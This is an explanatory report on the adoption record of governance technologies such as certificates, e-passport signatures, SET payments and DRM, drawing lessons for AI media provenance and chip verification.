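# Infrastructure technologies promoted as governance fixes: their adoption record and what it implies for AI provenance and compute verification

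## What governance infrastructure is and how its adoption is measured

Governance infrastructure consists of shared technical systems that many parties must deploy before anyone can use them to check or enforce a rule. Since the 1990s, companies, standards bodies and governments have promoted such systems as answers to governance problems: digital certificates against fraud, copy control against piracy, trusted computing against insecure machines, machine-readable labels against unreliable web pages, and blockchains as a basis for identity. Adoption of most of these technologies stalled for the purposes their promoters intended, though parts of several became widely used for more limited ones. Two current AI policy proposals are of the same kind. One would attach signed records of origin to photographs, video and AI-generated media, and the other would let governments check where exported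 AI chips are. How much to expect of these proposals, and how soon, depends partly on how widely the earlier technologies were adopted, which depends on what counts as adoption.

The closest term in the research literature is "agent infrastructure". Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, define it as technical systems and shared protocols outside AI agents (AI systems that plan and carry out actions) that shape how the agents affect their surroundings. They compare it to traffic lights and camera-enforced speed limits, which change the road rather than the driver, as driver training does. Some of their proposals, such as a tool for undoing agents' mistakes, help a company even if no one else adopts them. Others, such as an ID for agents, have no value until other parties recognise them. Governance infrastructure also depends on others deploying it.

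### Why policymakers want it

Ordinary enforcement is expensive because somebody has to catch each offender. Enforcing a speed limit requires patrols, and enforcing a ban on forged documents requires trained inspectors. Building a rule into a machine seems to remove that cost, since the rule then applies to everyone who uses the machine.

Legal scholars described the appeal of governing through technology early. Reidenberg (1998), in *Lex Informatica*, argued that technical capabilities and design choices impose rules on a network's users, and that policymakers should understand and encourage such rule-making. James Grimmelmann, in *Regulation by Software*, wrote that software differs from law and other constraints in that it applies rules without further human intervention and prevents forbidden acts instead of punishing them afterwards.

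The internet's basic protocols move data without regard to who sent it or what it contains. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, an essay from around the time of his book *Code*, Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, named two additions that would make it possible to regulate online behaviour: systems for certifying facts about users, such as that someone is over 18, and systems for rating content. "Commerce is building these other architectures; the government can help," he wrote. He meant this as a warning about liberty and privacy, and he worried much more about how companies would design such systems than about whether anyone would use them.

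When a government replaces patrols with equipment, it no longer has to police millions of people one by one, and the effort shifts to getting the equipment installed and used. That requires manufacturers to build it in, owners to leave it on, and someone to act on the results, though they may gain nothing by doing so. The approach still has appeal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for technical infrastructure, standards and protocols to govern how AI agents interact, including external systems for identifying agents and for detecting and remedying what they do.

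### How a signature check works

Much of this infrastructure relies on digital signatures. A digital signature is data made with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can use it to check who signed a file and whether the file has changed since. For example, if a press photographer's camera signs every picture, a newspaper that receives one can check it this way.

*Authenticated Camera Capture*, by Starling Lab, a research group at Stanford, describes the step inside the camera. The camera's built-in software computes a hash, a short string calculated from the picture's pixels and metadata (details such as the time and camera settings). Changing even one pixel produces a different hash. The software then signs the hash with a private key that the manufacturer installed at the factory, and appends the signature to the image file. The newspaper recomputes the hash from the picture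 and metadata it received, and uses the matching public key to check the signature against that hash. Unless someone has stolen the private key or broken the algorithm, the check succeeds only for the file that the camera signed.

The newspaper now knows which key signed the picture, but not whose key it is. To find out, it needs a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named person, site or device. A certification authority issues the certificate. NIST, the US standards agency, describes such an authority as a trusted party whose signature binds the key to its owner. The newspaper checks the certificate with the authority's own public key, which it must already hold and have some reason to trust.

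The newspaper is the relying party, meaning the person or system that checks a signature or credential and acts on the result. The newspaper acts by printing the picture or holding it back. Several definitions in NIST's glossary entry for *relying party* include this second step, describing a party that relies on a credential "typically to process a transaction or grant access" to something.

Canon (2026) offers news organisations a working version of this arrangement. Its system issues certificates, applies trusted timestamps and verifies the history of pictures from its EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II cameras. It follows the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that defines signed records of where a file came from and how it changed.

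A valid signature is little evidence that a picture is true. According to IPTC, the news industry's standards body, software that reads C2PA records extracts what the creator or publisher put there and confirms that nobody has tampered with it since. It does not use AI to check the content. A camera that signs its photographs would also sign a photograph of a doctored print.

### Four stages of adoption

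In the newspaper example, the newspaper can decide not to look even when everything else is in place. Adoption therefore needs more than one measure, and four stages are enough to cover it.

| Stage | What it means | In the newspaper example |
|---|---|---|
| Specified | A standard exists | Engineers have agreed a format for signed pictures |
| Shipped | Products contain it | Cameras on sale can sign |
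| Used | People switch it on | Photographers turn signing on |
| Relied on | Decisions depend on it | An editor holds back a picture whose signature fails |

Internet engineers draw similar lines. Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, an Internet Architecture Board document based on case studies, listed three signs that a protocol has failed: mainstream products do not implement it, nobody deploys it (or the devices that contain it leave it disabled), or no application uses it. They added that these are symptoms of failure, not explanations. Their list ends at use, which is enough for a protocol that moves data. A rule also needs reliance, because a check constrains nobody if no decision depends on its result.

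Robert Fichman and Chris Kemerer, in *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, called the distance between stages of information technology adoption in firms an assimilation gap. Firms may buy a technology widely but deploy it sparsely, so counting purchases gives a false picture of its progress and prospects. Fichman and Kemerer compared acquisition with deployment, but their definition, which Swanson quotes in a survey of the field, covers the gap between any two events in the process.

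Electronic passports show how wide the gap can get. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets passport standards, explains the design in *ePassport Basics*. Each issuing state runs one national certification authority. It certifies the "document signers" whose keys sign the data on each passport's chip. A border system abroad checks the chip's signature against the signer's certificate, and the signer's certificate against the national one. Issuing states commonly retire a signing key after three months or 100,000 documents, whichever comes first, so border agencies regularly need new certificates from other countries.

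The United States required some countries to issue passports with signed chips but did not fully check the signatures. Countries in its Visa Waiver Program, whose citizens can make short visits without a visa, have had to issue these e-passports since 2007, according to Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, McCaskill Urge Customs and Border Protection to Turn On Anti-Forgery Features* (2018). In *Border Security* (2010), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that the Department of Homeland Security build the systems needed to verify the signatures fully. The department agreed, but in January 2014 its border agency, Customs and Border Protection, said it would not build them. The agency had higher priorities for limited resources, and its officials doubted that the systems would add enough to the biometric and biographic checks they already ran on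 foreign visitors. Officers could compare the data on American passports with the State Department's own records.

Four years later, officers could download and read the data on the chips but still had no software to tell whether someone had altered it, according to the trade publication HSToday. Passports from visa-waiver countries thus scored close to 100% on "shipped" but zero on "relied on" for the signature, although officers did use the chips to read data. ICAO (2019) states that where a border cannot validate the electronic data, an e-passport "provides no added security" over an ordinary machine-readable one.

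Customs and Border Protection deployed signature checking in June 2022, fifteen years after the requirement on visa-waiver countries took effect. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Applauds CBP for Upgrading Borders Security* reports that the system had validated more than 3 million passports and contributed to 12 arrests, or fewer than one arrest per 250,000 passports. This rate lends some support to the agency's earlier doubts about the benefit, although it leaves out any forgers whom the check deterred.

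Worldwide figures are harder to interpret. ICAO runs a directory through which states share the certificates that border systems need. In 2019 more than 140 states and other entities issued e-passports, and 66 took part in the directory. In 2023 ICAO's secretary general said that more than 165 of its 193 member states issued them, as reported in Biometric Update's *ICAO TRIP symposium underscores the vital role of technology and innovation*. The directory had 107 participants at the end of 2025, according to ICAO's *PKD Board Annual Report 2025* (2026). The ratio of participants to issuers is not a reliance rate, because the 107 include the United Nations, the European Union and Hong Kong, and states can also exchange certificates directly. Membership also doesn't prove that a country's border officers use the certificates. In autumn 2025 ICAO's assembly was still calling on member states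 to use the directory's data in border control, which suggests that many did not.

### Promised roles and narrower roles

A technology can also reach the last stage in a narrower role than its promised role, which is the governance job its promoters publicly said it would do. A narrower role is a smaller job that the technology ended up doing, usually for whoever deployed it.

Thaler and Aboba account for this by scoring protocols on purpose as well as scale. One of their successes is the Address Resolution Protocol, which computers on a local network use to find each other's hardware addresses. Its designers intended it for many kinds of network, but its enormous spread was mostly for one combination, internet traffic over Ethernet. Thaler and Aboba even suggest narrowing a protocol's purpose to get it deployed at all. A narrower role can therefore be a good outcome for an engineer, but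 it may not solve the problem that a policymaker was counting on the protocol to fix.

Most of the famous examples have been adopted, if any use counts. Web certificates, copy control on streaming services and security chips in PCs are all widely used. Browsers routinely use certificates to confirm that they have reached the right site and to encrypt the connection, but a valid certificate doesn't show a shopper that the shop is honest. Streaming services use copy control to stop subscribers from saving films, yet pirated copies of the same films still circulate. Windows 11 officially requires a security chip, though some owners bypass the requirement, and it had reached a 72% share among versions of Windows in 2026, according to TechSpot's *Windows 11 hits 72% share*. Microsoft presents the chip's signed reports on a machine's state as a basis for compliance policies, which employers use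 to decide which computers may access company data. This is a real use, but a much narrower one than making computers in general trustworthy to strangers.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. If, say, 3 of 12 comparable technologies had reached their promised role within ten years, the base rate would be 25%, and a forecaster would start there before considering the details of a new proposal. Another reference class, such as all internet security standards, might give quite a different rate.

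The five stalled cases (certificates for email, contracts and card payments; copy control; trusted computing; web labels; blockchain identity) cannot by themselves show how often such technologies succeed, because they were chosen for having stalled. If they were the only failures among 50 comparable technologies, the success rate would be 90%. If only six such technologies had ever existed and the sixth had succeeded, the rate would be about 17%. The five histories would be the same in both situations. The stalled cases therefore need to be compared with technologies that did spread, such as web encryption. These comparison cases add some of the successes missing from the count. They also help prevent a false diagnosis, since a slow start or a clumsy design can look like the cause of failure until the same trait turns up in a success. But they were chosen because they spread, so the combined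 list is still not a random sample.

Whether a technology counts as a failure also depends on when its adoption is measured. Thaler and Aboba advise allowing an average protocol 5 to 10 years before judging it a failure, but even that was too short for e-passports at the US border. The State Department issued its first e-passports in 2005, according to GAO. By 2014, Customs and Border Protection had ruled out checking their signatures, so a base rate compiled that year would have counted them as a failure, which was no longer correct by the summer of 2022.

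## Certificates for signing email, contracts and card payments

During the 1990s, security companies and standards bodies planned for everyone online to hold a personal certificate and use it with strangers. The plan relied on a public key infrastructure (PKI), which is the certification authorities, directories and software behind the certificates. Wilson's *Rethinking PKI* describes the certificate as an all-purpose digital identity, a kind of electronic passport. People would use their certificates to exchange confidential email or sign contracts, and online shops would use them to check that a card's real owner was paying.

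The plan promised large profits. *Risks of PKI*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, pointed out that certificates cost almost nothing to make, so an authority could dream of selling one a year to every internet user. The research firm IDC expected yearly sales of PKI products to pass $1.2 billion by 2003, up from $125 million in 1998, according to Chen's *PKI Starts to Deliver* (2001). By 2005 many certificate issuers had gone out of business and only a few companies made money from PKI, as Lopez, Oppliger and Pernul (2005) reported in *Why have public key infrastructures failed so far?*

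### Sending one signed and encrypted email

Two systems competed to secure email. Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) in 1991, and it became popular with privacy advocates. Its users vouch for one another's keys instead of relying on certification authorities. S/MIME relies on certificates from such authorities. The company RSA Data Security developed it in the early 1990s, internet engineers standardised it in 1999, and office mail programs such as Microsoft Outlook support it. The two systems do not work together. Clark, van Oorschot and colleagues suggest in *Securing Email* (2018) that the resulting indecision held back secure email in general.

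Suppose a woman wants to send her accountant a signed and encrypted tax form with S/MIME. She signs it with her own private key, as the press photographer's camera does. She encrypts it with the accountant's public key, and only his private key can decrypt it. She therefore needs her own certificate and a copy of his.

To get a certificate for signing email, a user generates a pair of keys on her computer, has an authority check who she is (or at least that she controls her email address), and loads the certificate file into her mail program. *The Value of User-Visible Internet Cryptography* (2013) counted eight or nine steps for loading the file alone, depending on the program. Buying the certificate is no easier. In the FOSDEM conference talk *Analysis of the S/MIME ecosystem*, researchers described buying from all ten S/MIME vendors on Mozilla's list of trusted authorities. They recorded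 the time and clicks each purchase took, read the privacy policies, and found none of the ten satisfactory.

Next she publishes the certificate in an online directory or attaches it to a signed message, so that others can write to her securely. Large employers do this for their staff, but people without an IT department have to do it themselves.

Then she looks for the accountant's certificate. If he never got one, she cannot encrypt, even if she has prepared everything on her own side. If a directory lists several people with his name, she has to know which one he is. *Risks of PKI* mentions a company with five employees called J. Wilson, four of them named John.

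She also has to check that his certificate is still good. If a thief takes the accountant's laptop, the authority should add his certificate to a list of revoked ones. Her mail program should then fetch the list and check it for his certificate and the others in the chain that vouches for it. Few mail programs checked for revocation, according to *Risks of PKI*. PGP left the job to its users. Zimmermann's guide, which Clark and colleagues quote, told anyone with a compromised key to get the word out quickly.

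Finally, she must keep her private key for as long as she wants to read her encrypted mail. Nobody can reset a lost key the way a website resets a password. If she reads email on both a phone and a laptop, she needs the key on both. Her mail provider can no longer read the messages, so it cannot search them for her or scan them for spam and malware.

### Where users dropped out

In 1999 Alma Whitten and J. D. Tygar watched people attempt most of these steps with PGP 5.0. Clark and colleagues credit the test with helping to shape research on usable security. Twelve experienced email users played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to sign and encrypt a secret itinerary and send it to five team members. Four succeeded. Three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted, and one of those three appeared to believe that the software had encrypted it automatically.

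Most of the trouble involved the recipients' keys. Eleven participants worked out how to encrypt something, but seven of them used only their own public keys, so the team could not read the result. Four of the twelve never obtained the team's keys, and only three of the eight who did wondered aloud whether to trust them. Participants had less trouble publishing their own public keys. Ten managed it, though some feared they were about to publish their private keys too.

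Later software was still hard to use. *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt*, a 2015 test of the PGP browser extension Mailvelope, asked pairs of people to write to each other. Nine pairs failed, and only one of those nine exchanged public keys, according to BuzzFeed News. One participant said, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called."

Laboratory tests may understate what determined people can do, because the volunteers have no real secrets to protect. *The Motivated Can Encrypt (Even with PGP)* (2021) followed members of nine American social movement groups who had chosen to attend a PGP workshop. Six to 40 months later, more than half still used PGP, even though simple encrypted messaging apps such as Signal had become common. Many people can therefore manage PGP if they have training and a reason to persist. But fear of surveillance does not explain who kept using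 it, since participants with riskier activism were less likely to do so.

The best measurement of ordinary use comes from *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (Stransky, Wiese and colleagues, 2022), which analysed 81.6 million emails that 37,089 users at one large university sent or received over 27 years. Only 5.46% of the users had ever used S/MIME or PGP. Senders had signed 2.8% of the emails and encrypted 0.06%. Signing is easier because, unlike encryption, it doesn't require the recipient to have a key.

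Stransky and colleagues also found that S/MIME users rarely encrypted their emails even when they no longer had to find keys. Among users who had already exchanged certificates, an average of only 3.36% of emails were encrypted. These users had completed the steps that had stopped Whitten and Tygar's participants. Stransky and colleagues blame the continuing burden of managing keys, and they found that people with several mail programs signed and encrypted less. Lack of interest could also explain the low rate. In the surveys and interviews that Clark and colleagues reviewed, people commonly said they were not worried about their email or saw no need to protect it. Many members of one activist organisation thought routine encryption was paranoid.

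S/MIME email certificates are plentiful. Öndarö, Kaspereit and colleagues (2025), in *S/MINE*, collected 41.7 million certificates from 2,879 public address-book servers, and 38.4 million of them were suitable for S/MIME. These totals count the certificates organisations have published, including expired ones, so they provide little evidence of how many people sign or encrypt email.

Many of these certificates also fail to meet the industry's own rules. The CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate issuers and software makers, introduced baseline requirements for S/MIME in 2023. Wang (2025), in *Why Most S/MIME Certificates Are Still Missing the Mark*, reports that the researchers ran a compliance checker on nearly 10 million certificates and millions failed basic checks. Wang's employer, DigiCert, sells certificates and wrote the checker, but Öndarö and colleagues also found that most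 certificates from trusted issuers did not comply. They considered the overall trend good because weak algorithms were disappearing. Wang attributes the slow progress to email's lack of a central enforcer, whereas web browsers can refuse a website's certificate.

### Signature laws

Legislators tried to encourage the use of certificate-based signatures in contracts by giving the signatures legal force. Utah passed a digital signature act in 1995 and later repealed it. Wilson classes Utah's law as prescriptive. Such laws deny legal rights to electronic transactions unless the parties use an approved technology, typically PKI from government-licensed authorities. Malaysia, Italy, South Korea and India also chose this approach. Critics said it could stifle innovation and restrict trade.

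The US government took a different route when President Clinton signed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN) on 30 June 2000. PKI's supporters welcomed it. Chuck Chamberlain, a US Postal Service manager who had urged the agency to invest in PKI ten years earlier, told Chen that the act gave credibility to secure online transactions. Chen attributed much of the expected growth in PKI sales to E-SIGN and new privacy rules.

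But E-SIGN does not favor any technology. It lets the parties to a contract choose what kind of electronic signature to use, and a typed name or a click on "I agree" can be enough. The act therefore removed a legal obstacle to electronic contracts without giving most people a reason to buy a certificate. The European Union, Japan, Hong Kong and Singapore adopted a compromise that Wilson calls two-tier law. Parties can choose a technology, but signatures that meet a higher standard get stronger legal presumptions. When Wilson wrote, only public key technology met that standard.

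### Card payments

SET (Secure Electronic Transaction) was the most ambitious attempt to give consumers certificates. Visa and MasterCard created it, and its May 1997 specification filled three books and nearly 1,000 pages, according to *The SET Standard & E-Commerce*.

Jarupunphol and Mitchell's *Failures of SET Implementation* describes how a purchase with SET worked. The shopper first registered for a certificate and installed a digital wallet program. To pay, the shopper typed a password into the wallet, which signed the transaction. The wallet then encrypted the order so that only the shop could read it, and the card details so that only the shop's bank could. The shop never saw the card number, so a dishonest shop could not steal it, and someone who had only copied a card number could not produce the signature.

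SET's rival, SSL (Secure Sockets Layer), did much less. It encrypted the connection between the browser and the shop, and the shopper typed in a card number. Only the shop needed a certificate, and this use of certificates did spread. SSL could not stop a shop from misusing the number or a thief from typing in a stolen one. But it was already in wide use when Datamation's *On your mark, get SET, wait!* described SET as still "cumbersome and slow to arrive". A Chase Manhattan executive told the magazine that SET's advantages meant little if the products did not work together.

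Jarupunphol and Mitchell thought that registering for a certificate and installing a wallet would be too difficult for less experienced internet users, who were the majority, and they noted that most shopping sites had stayed with SSL. SET also required the extra work from shoppers, although merchants usually bore the loss when somebody paid with a stolen card number. A merchant who insisted on SET would have turned away every customer without a wallet.

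By April 2001 Visa had moved away from SET and PKI for many home banking uses. Its head of e-commerce authentication told Chen that it was unreasonable to assume that all consumers would have certificates. Visa had meanwhile proposed 3D SET, a version that moved the shopper's part of the process to a server at the card-issuing bank. Visa now promotes 3-D Secure, which divides the work between the same parties and lets the bank check the shopper without a personal certificate.

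### Competing explanations

Lopez and colleagues sorted the reasons for PKI's failure into four groups. One technical reason is the standard certificate format, which is so flexible that products from different companies often fail to work together. The format also relies on a worldwide system of unique names, and few such systems work in practice. Certificate authorities were supposed to recognise one another's certificates, but each tended to argue that its own checks were better than its competitors'.

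A certificate authority needs secure premises, specialised staff and evaluated equipment before it can sell anything. National signature laws even regulated the thickness of its walls. Customers also faced high costs, with Chen citing an estimate of more than $11 million over three years for a system managing 500,000 certificates, or about $22 per certificate. Certificates are hard to charge for because they aren't useful on their own. After Switzerland's main provider closed in 2001, a group of companies and organisations tried to write a business case for a public PKI, with little success.

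The legal reasons concern liability. German law made providers liable for technical failures and staff misconduct, which obliged them to hold reserves or buy insurance. Certificate holders were wary because the law might bind them to anything their key had signed, even a statement they knew nothing about. The social reasons include poor usability, users' ignorance of the risks, and a misunderstanding of trust. People come to trust one another slowly, through experience, and a certificate from a third party cannot replace that.

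Lopez and colleagues considered the economic problem the most important. Few people would buy a certificate without applications that used it, and few developers would write such applications while hardly anyone had a certificate. They argued that if this problem were solved, the technical and social ones could be comparatively simple. The university data count against this argument, because the S/MIME users there had certificates, compatible software and correspondents with certificates, but still encrypted very little.

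*Analysis of August 2003 Followup Survey on Obstacles to PKI Deployment* (Hanna, 2003), a draft report for the standards consortium OASIS, describes a survey that asked people to divide ten points among 15 obstacles. Of the 74 respondents, more than half were IT managers, consultants or software developers, and almost all had been among the 216 who answered a first survey in June. The table gives the average points for the top four obstacles and three lower ones.

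| Rank | Obstacle | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lack of support in applications | 1.76 |
| 2 | High costs | 1.26 |
| 3 | Poor understanding of PKI | 1.06 |
| 4 | More attention to the technology than to the need for it | 1.01 |
| 8 | Difficulty for end users | 0.59 |
| 13 | Insufficient need | 0.29 |
| 14 | Difficulty of revoking certificates | 0.25 |

Respondents ranked document signing first and secure email second among the applications that most needed better support. Major mail programs already supported S/MIME, so the top complaint cannot simply mean that applications lacked the feature. Cost came second among the obstacles, which fits the economic explanation.

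The low score for "insufficient need" is harder to accept, given what ordinary users told researchers about email. The survey's respondents had volunteered twice to answer questions about PKI, and most had used it or considered using it. Hanna suspected that their experience also made them less likely to notice usability problems. The survey is good evidence of what frustrated people trying to deploy certificates, but it did not cover the much larger group who had never wanted one.

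### Certificates in closed communities

Wilson replies to the critics that certificates work well when a defined group uses them for a defined purpose. A health insurer needs to know that a registered doctor sent a claim, and a certificate from the medical register can show this without proving the doctor's identity in general. The insurer's software can check the certificate, and the contract between insurer and doctor already settles who is liable. Wilson compares such certificates to business cards rather than passports, and lists tax returns, customs reports and patent applications among the good uses.

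Several early projects fit this description. The US Postal Service had been losing about $80 million a year to tampering with postage meters. It issued hundreds of thousands of certificates to people who bought postage online, and told Chen that fraud losses had fallen significantly. PersonalPath, which served health insurers, gave certificates to nurses who worked from home and saved more than $1.5 million a year by using the internet instead of leased lines. Another secure login might have allowed the same saving. American Express put a certificate in its Blue card that worked only for the company's own purposes, so cardholders had no extra terms to read and could not use it to sign ordinary email.

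Öndarö and colleagues could trace only 20% of the certificates they collected to a widely trusted authority. An outsider's mail program would not accept the others without extra setup, which also suggests that many serve a single organisation or group. The evidence is not conclusive, since nearly a quarter of the S/MIME certificates contained an address at a free email provider, and public address books may not be typical. The CA/Browser Forum's *2025-12-03 Minutes of the S/MIME Certificate Working Group* (2025) record a warning from Stephen Davidson of DigiCert on the second point.

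Because few people bought certificates, some politicians proposed that governments issue them on identity cards, which can reach many more people. Estonia did this. An Estonian reader commenting on Cranmer's blog post *Why email is hard, part 8* (2015) reported that people used the cards to sign contracts and confirm bank transfers but hardly ever to secure email. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that having a certificate was not enough to make people use it for every purpose its designers intended.

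### Signing at the mail server

Email has a widely used signature, DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), but its users rarely know about it. The sender's mail server does the signing. If the woman writing to her accountant had an address at example.com, that company's server would sign her message and selected header lines, such as the sender and subject, with the company's private key, and add a line naming example.com as the signer. The accountant's mail server would fetch the matching public key from the domain name system, the internet's address directory, and check the signature before he saw the message.

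This design removes every step the woman had to take with S/MIME. She needs no certificate, and the accountant needs no key of his own. The company publishes its key in a directory that mail servers already consult to deliver email. The signature leaves the text readable, so spam filters and search still work.

Cranmer estimated in 2015 that one to two billion of the world's roughly four billion active email addresses used DKIM, compared with a few million for S/MIME and at most a few hundred thousand for PGP. These figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude, but the gap is far larger than that. Cranmer attributes the spread of DKIM, then about seven years old, to its narrow purpose and its value in filtering spam, which gave mail providers their own strong reason to install it. The largest webmail companies, which together had about a billion accounts, all used it, so a few companies'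 decisions covered a large share of the world's users.

DKIM offers much less than the 1990s plan did. A valid signature shows that a server authorised by example.com sent the message and that nobody has since changed the signed parts. It does not show which person sent it, and a fraudster who registers a misleading domain name can sign mail from it correctly. DKIM also does not keep the message secret from the mail companies.

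Clark and colleagues, summarising earlier measurements, wrote that the top providers used DKIM but many smaller organisations lagged behind, and that few servers rejected mail with an invalid signature. Coverage looks higher when measured by messages instead of servers, because the big providers handle so much of the traffic. More than 94% of the mail arriving at Gmail carried some form of authentication, according to a Google and university study described in Simply Mail Solutions' *Study finds email security improving*, though that figure includes methods other than DKIM. A later standard, DMARC, lets a domain's owner publish instructions for handling mail that fails the checks, including mail whose visible sender address does not match the domain that signed it.

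## Digital rights management for music, film and broadcasts

Digital rights management (DRM) limits what customers can do with a song, film or broadcast after they receive it. In the late 1990s record labels and film studios promoted it as a way for devices to enforce copyright, because the internet was making enforcement through the courts slow and expensive. According to *Method to Their Madness* (Levy, 2000), an American label could make a US internet provider take down pirated songs, but it first had to find them and send a notice, and the cost grew with the number of files. If the site was abroad, the label might never learn who ran it. The web then held about 500,000 files in MP3, a compressed format without copy control, and some observers guessed that more than 90% of the MP3 files in circulation were unauthorised. Players that refused unauthorised copies would have spared the labels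 much of this work.

### The locked file and its key

A typical DRM system has an encrypted file, a licence that lists what the customer may do with it, and a player that enforces the licence. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (Biddle, England and colleagues) gives "play once" and "play on these three hosts" as example licence terms. Suppose a customer buys a song that she may play on up to five computers, as Apple's iTunes store once allowed. When she presses play, the player checks that her computer is one of the five, decrypts the song with a key and sends the sound to her speakers. It must also stop her from saving the decrypted song or separating it from its licence.

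Encryption protects music less well than it protects email. An accountant who receives an encrypted tax form guards his key because he wants to keep the form secret. The buyer of a song may not care about keeping it secret, and she has both the encrypted file and everything needed to unlock it, because the song has to play. The seller can only hide the key inside the player. Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, wrote in his open letter *Thoughts on Music* (2007) that "there is no theory of protecting content other than keeping secrets". People kept discovering Apple's secrets, so the company kept replacing them. Some companies proposed hardware that would report to content owners what software a computer was running, but in the early 2000s DRM on PCs relied on software alone.

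### The Secure Digital Music Initiative

In 1998 the record labels' trade association, the Recording Industry Association of America, tried to stop Diamond Multimedia from shipping the Rio, a portable MP3 player. It failed to get a preliminary injunction and in December organised the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), which more than 100 music and technology companies joined. Leonardo Chiariglione, SDMI's executive director, recalls in *Opening Content Protection* that the first meeting, in February 1999, drew more than 300 people. By June SDMI had a specification for portable players. It set security requirements but did not choose a file format or encryption system, so two compliant players might not play the same songs.

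Old music was a harder problem because people already owned billions of unencrypted CDs, which a player that blocked unprotected music could not have played. SDMI therefore planned to embed an inaudible watermark in new releases, a technique that AI companies now use to mark synthetic media. A compliant player would play anything without the watermark freely. If it detected one, it would run a second test to determine whether the copy was legitimate. According to Levy, the proposed rules would have let a listener make four copies from an original, then required them to go back to the original to make more.

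SDMI chose the first watermark in 1999 but never agreed on the second test. In May 2001 it suspended the work, saying there was "no consensus" for any combination of the proposed technologies. Its spokesman told the trade publication TWICE that decisions required near-unanimity. Chiariglione, who had left by then, says the reason was technical and that expert listeners could hear all of the candidates. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist whose team had found weaknesses in the technology, gives a different account in Princeton CITP's *A Perfectly Compatible Form of Incompatibility*. He mentions serious internal disagreements and a failed attempt to suppress his team's paper with threats under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law against bypassing copy control.

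A better watermark would have removed the technical objection, but SDMI's members also disagreed about how much protection was needed. The labels wanted perfect protection, while device makers wanted to start selling with enough protection "to keep honest people honest", as Levy put it. Biddle and colleagues concluded that watermark detectors were unlikely to spread unless the law required them, because a player with a detector is less useful than a competitor's player without one. A manufacturer outside SDMI could leave the detector out. One SDMI member told TWICE that support had also eroded because the labels were adopting various other DRM systems for their own download services.

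### The broadcast flag

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried to require copy control for television through the broadcast flag, a digital code in the signal that marked a programme as not to be redistributed. In November 2003 the FCC ordered that all devices able to receive digital broadcasts, including computers, must recognise the flag if made on or after 1 July 2005. Studios and broadcasters had argued that, without protection, they would move their most valuable programmes to pay television. The FCC agreed that action was necessary, although it conceded that widespread retransmission over the internet was "not imminent". Thousands of people wrote to object.

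Nine library and consumer organisations challenged the order in court. A librarian at North Carolina State University described helping a professor put short clips from a Spanish-language talk show online for a distance-learning class. The FCC did not dispute that this was lawful, but the flag would probably have prevented it.

In May 2005, less than two months before the deadline, a federal appeals court struck down the order in *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*. Congress had given the FCC power over television sets only while they were receiving a broadcast, but the flag had no effect until the broadcast was complete. The FCC had acknowledged that this might be the first time it had used its general powers over manufacturers in this way. In TV Technology's *Appeals Court Strikes Down Broadcast Flag*, the president of the National Association of Broadcasters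 warned that viewers might lose "the very best programming offered on local television".

The court did not consider whether the flag would have worked. The order covered only new equipment, so the flag would have had no effect on receivers already in use, which could have stayed in service for years. A mandate on manufacturers solves the problem that made SDMI fail, but it takes effect only as fast as people replace their televisions.

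### Copy-protected CDs

Record labels could act alone on CDs, which they manufactured themselves. But the CD format had no encryption, so the protection had to come from software that the disc installed on the buyer's computer. Several labels tried this. Sony BMG, then the second-largest, used a program called XCP on some discs and MediaMax on others. Both programs limited the number of copies a buyer could make and prevented direct transfer to an iPod.

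On 31 October 2005 the security expert Mark Russinovich revealed that XCP contained a rootkit, a tool that hides files and programs from a computer's owner and operating system. Other malicious software could use it to hide too, and within days some did. The antivirus company F-Secure had warned Sony BMG four weeks earlier (Mulligan and Perzanowski, 2007, *The Magnificence of the Disaster*). Even after Russinovich's post, a Sony BMG executive said on the radio that most people "don't even know what a rootkit is, so why should they care". MediaMax created a different security hole. Both programs also sent Sony BMG a code for the CD and the listener's internet address, although the licence agreement stated that they collected no such information. Sony BMG's first online tool for removing XCP opened another hole as serious as the rootkit.

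Sony BMG recalled 4.7 million XCP discs, about 2.6 million of them unsold, at a cost of roughly $6.5 million. It never formally recalled the roughly 20 million MediaMax discs it had distributed, but it stopped making them in December 2005. Musicians complained publicly, and the band My Morning Jacket sent more than 100 fans unprotected copies of its album.

Buyers who knew about the software avoided albums that carried it. One XCP album ranked 887th on Amazon's music chart two days after the disclosure and 25,802nd by the Thanksgiving weekend, though the recall had begun by then and would have reduced sales anyway. In physical shops, where customers saw no online reviews, the album's sales hardly changed.

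The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, reached a settlement with Sony BMG over its copy-protected CDs. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2007) says the company had to print the restrictions on the packaging, ask for consent before installing anything, provide a way to remove the software, and pay customers up to $150 for damage caused by trying to remove XCP. Kaplan reported in SC Magazine that by then Sony BMG said it was releasing no CDs that installed copy-limiting software and had no plans to do so. The FTC did not ban protected CDs, so a label could still sell them, but it would have had to tell every customer about the drawbacks.

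### One copy is enough

Biddle and colleagues at Microsoft had argued in 2002 that efforts like these could not stop piracy. They used "darknet" for all the networks and technologies through which people share copies, from file-sharing programs to discs passed between friends. Their argument assumed that some users will always obtain a widely distributed work in a form they can copy, that people will copy things that interest them if they can, and that people have fast connections to one another.

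If all three hold, a single unprotected copy can eventually supply everyone, however well the other copies are protected. The strength of the protection matters less than how easily copies spread. Even a weak DRM system works well among isolated groups of friends, because a copy that leaks in one group does not reach the others. Once everyone can search a shared index, a copy leaked anywhere is available to all of them.

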